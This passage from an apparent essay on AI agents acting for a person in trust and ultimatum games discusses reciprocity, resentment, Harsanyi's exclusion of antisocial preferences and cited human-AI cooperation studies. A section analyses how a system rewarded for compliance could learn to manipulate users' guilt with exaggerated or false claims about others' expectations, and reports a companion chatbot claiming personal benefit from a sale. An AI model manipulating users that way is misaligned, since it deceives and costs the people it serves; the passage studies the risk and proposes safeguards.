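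The averages do not show some important differences, though. Zhou and colleagues did not code who received the machine's earnings. None of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria, so the results mostly describe simpler machines.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested a much newer system, GPT-5.2. In the experiment, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the AI. Without conversation, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated slightly more with the AI than with a person.

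They seemed to use different strategies, however. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and accounted for 40% of players. With the AI, it accounted for none, and the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally. But the AI rarely defected first, and both strategies produce the same moves until a partner defects. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that their data do not cleanly separate the two.

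High cooperation is not evidence that these players cared about the AI either, because a selfish player can gain from cooperating once the chance of another round reaches 35%, and in these games it was 80%. The 2026 review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* distinguishes responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to reciprocate. People may respond to a machine's actions without feeling that obligation.

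In groups, whether a partner is labelled human or AI may matter less to cooperation than how the others behave. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation followed the group's behaviour, not the label. In a prisoner's dilemma, nearly half of participants both expected cooperation and cooperated themselves under either label.

A learner that has only seen B interact with people should treat the weights it has inferred for B as a starting guess when B's partner is a machine. It would need to record who benefits, who made the decision and what B knows about both.

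### The case for serving the whole motive

Suppose the system acts on B's behalf with other people. B is reciprocal, with a Y of 0.22, and thinks A puts the chance of sharing at one half. After A chooses Trust, sharing is worth 10.2 to B and keeping is worth 9.8. A system that maximised only his money would keep it, leaving him 4 richer but 0.4 worse off by his own standards.

B understands the payoffs and expects nothing in return, so the system has no obvious mistake to correct. Gratitude may be one of the things he values. If the designers removed it because it costs him money, they would replace his values with their own.

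The same reasoning seems to cover resentment. When a proposer who could have offered an even split offers B only 2 out of 10, B's utility is 0.64 higher if he rejects the offer, even though he loses 2 and the proposer loses 8. A system that fully respected his motive would reject the offer for him.

### Leaving out the wish to harm

The economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism that adds up people's preferences, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another.

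Adding up preferences without such a rule can favour harming someone if enough people hold a grudge against him. Suppose several people each put a weight of −0.33 on a man's payoff because he once treated them badly. If he loses 10, each of them gains 3.3. Three people's gains total 9.9, slightly less than his loss, but a fourth person brings the total to 13.2, and the sum then favours harming him.

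Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, considers the same problem for AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). He calls a negative weight on someone else's well-being negative altruism, and suggests that designers could reasonably make machines discount it. But he notes that envy and pride have the same mathematical form. People care a great deal about how they compare with others, and a machine that ignored every negative weight would ignore that concern as well as cruelty.

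One simple version of the rule treats any negative weight B puts on someone else's payoff as zero. B's weight is 0.55 after Trust, 0 in the control version and −0.33 after the low offer, so under this rule the system would share, keep and accept, respectively. It would still return kindness and could stop being generous to someone who had treated B badly, but it would not pay to hurt anyone.

The rule overrides B in only one of the three cases, but that case is debatable. Rejecting an offer destroys 8 that the proposer would have received, which looks like spite in a table of payoffs. But B is also refusing a deal that B finds insulting, and people normally have the right to refuse a deal. A filter that uses only weights and payoffs can't distinguish between these descriptions.

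Harsanyi's argument also concerns how to combine many people's preferences, so it applies less directly to a system that acts for one person, as a lawyer or agent does. Such a system could refuse to help B harm others while leaving him free to reject the offer himself.

### Punishment can protect cooperation

Resentment may also be useful. In a public goods experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2002), players could pay to reduce the earnings of other members of their group. They often punished people who contributed little, even though they would not be grouped with the same people again. Contributions were much higher than in games without punishment. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites this as evidence that sanctions sustain cooperation between people. It also reports a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced biases against partners that people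 assumed to be machines.

A system that filtered out resentment could therefore make B worse off. Suppose a selfish proposer must offer B either 5 or 2 out of 10. If she knows B will reject 2, she offers 5. If she knows B's system will accept anything above zero, she offers 2 and keeps 8. Filtering out B's resentment leaves him with 3 less and the proposer with 3 more.

One reply is that the system can value what punishment achieves without valuing the other person's suffering. It could announce in advance that it will reject low offers, because this policy brings B 5 instead of 2. It would not have to reject them all. If it rejects a share r of low offers, the proposer earns 8(1 − r) on average from each, compared with 5 from an even split, so rejecting slightly more than three in eight is enough to deter her.

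But the policy of rejecting low offers has to cover offers that nobody else will hear about, or proposers will make their low offers in private. The system will then sometimes reject an offer when accepting it would be better for both players at that moment. This would look the same as spite, although the system's designers could justify it by the better offers the policy brings. That justification fails if proposers do not know about the policy or cannot respond to it.

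Punishment can also fall on the wrong person. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, responders demanded an average of 4.17 when ChatGPT made the proposer's offer and 4.12 when a person made it. If they rejected ChatGPT's offer, the human proposer still lost the money, even when ChatGPT had been given the decision by chance. The difference is tiny, but if the purpose of rejection is to punish people for unfair intentions, responders should have demanded less when ChatGPT made the offer.

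### Making people guilty by raising expectations

Guilt creates a different danger, because a system can influence it without changing B's options. Suppose a company trains a system to persuade people to share, and rewards it whenever they do. B is guilt-averse, with a θ of 0.8, so he shares only if q, the probability he thinks A assigns to Share, is above 5/8.

At first he thinks A puts the chance at one half. The system then tells him that she is counting on him, which raises q to 0.9.

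| | Value of sharing to B | Value of keeping to B | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message (q = 0.5) | 8 | 8.8 | Keep |
| After the message (q = 0.9) | 8 | 6.24 | Share |

The system earns its reward, but B ends up with 8 instead of 8.8 because the message made keeping worse for him without making sharing any better. For any θ, a rise in q lowers the value of keeping and leaves the value of sharing unchanged, so higher expectations can never make B better off in this model.

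Reciprocity does not have this property. To make a purely reciprocal B share, a system would tell him that A expected little, which would make her trust seem kinder. If his Y is 0.22 and q falls from 0.75 to 0, he switches from keeping, worth 10.24, to sharing, worth 11.08. The system may have deceived him and cost him money, but he is better off by his own utility function.

A system could learn to manipulate guilt without anyone intending it. If it tries many messages and training reinforces those that work, it could learn to mention other people's expectations just because guilt-averse people then comply more often. B's choices would not reveal the harm. After the message he prefers sharing by 1.76, so a learner that ignored beliefs would conclude that the system had helped him do what he wanted.

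The message is harder to judge because it gives A 8 instead of nothing and raises the total money from 12 to 16. A designer who cared only about the total might approve, but B loses 4 because of a claim that may be false. In other settings, the money could go to the company that runs the system.

It is unclear how large the danger is, because experiments that told people what others really expected had mixed results. People feel less guilt towards machines, but this offers limited protection because a system can appeal to what another person expects.

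A system can also make claims about who benefits. Von Schenk and colleagues asked a newly created Replika, a companion chatbot, whether to buy its premium version. It encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT avoided a direct recommendation and said that payments did not benefit it personally. This informal comparison from 2023 did not test whether either answer affected sales. But their experiment suggests that such claims could matter, since people shared much more when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings.

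Rewarding the system for B's well-being instead of his compliance would help only if the designers measured it using the right beliefs. If they used B's beliefs after the message, the system would be rewarded for making him share, because sharing is then worth 8 and keeping 6.24. Using A's actual expectation avoids this. If she puts the chance that he shares at one half, the exaggeration lowers B's score from 8.8 to 8. The system would also need a rule against selective honesty, such as mentioning A's expectations only when they are high.

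An accurate message is harder to judge. Suppose A puts the chance of sharing at 0.9, but B thinks she puts it at 0.5. If the system says nothing, he keeps the money and feels only moderate guilt. If it tells him, he shares and ends up 0.8 worse off by the guilt formula. He would want to know if he cares about not letting A down, but not if he only wants to avoid feeling guilty. His choices between Share and Keep cannot show which motive he has. The system could learn more by letting him choose, before A's expectations come up, whether to hear them.
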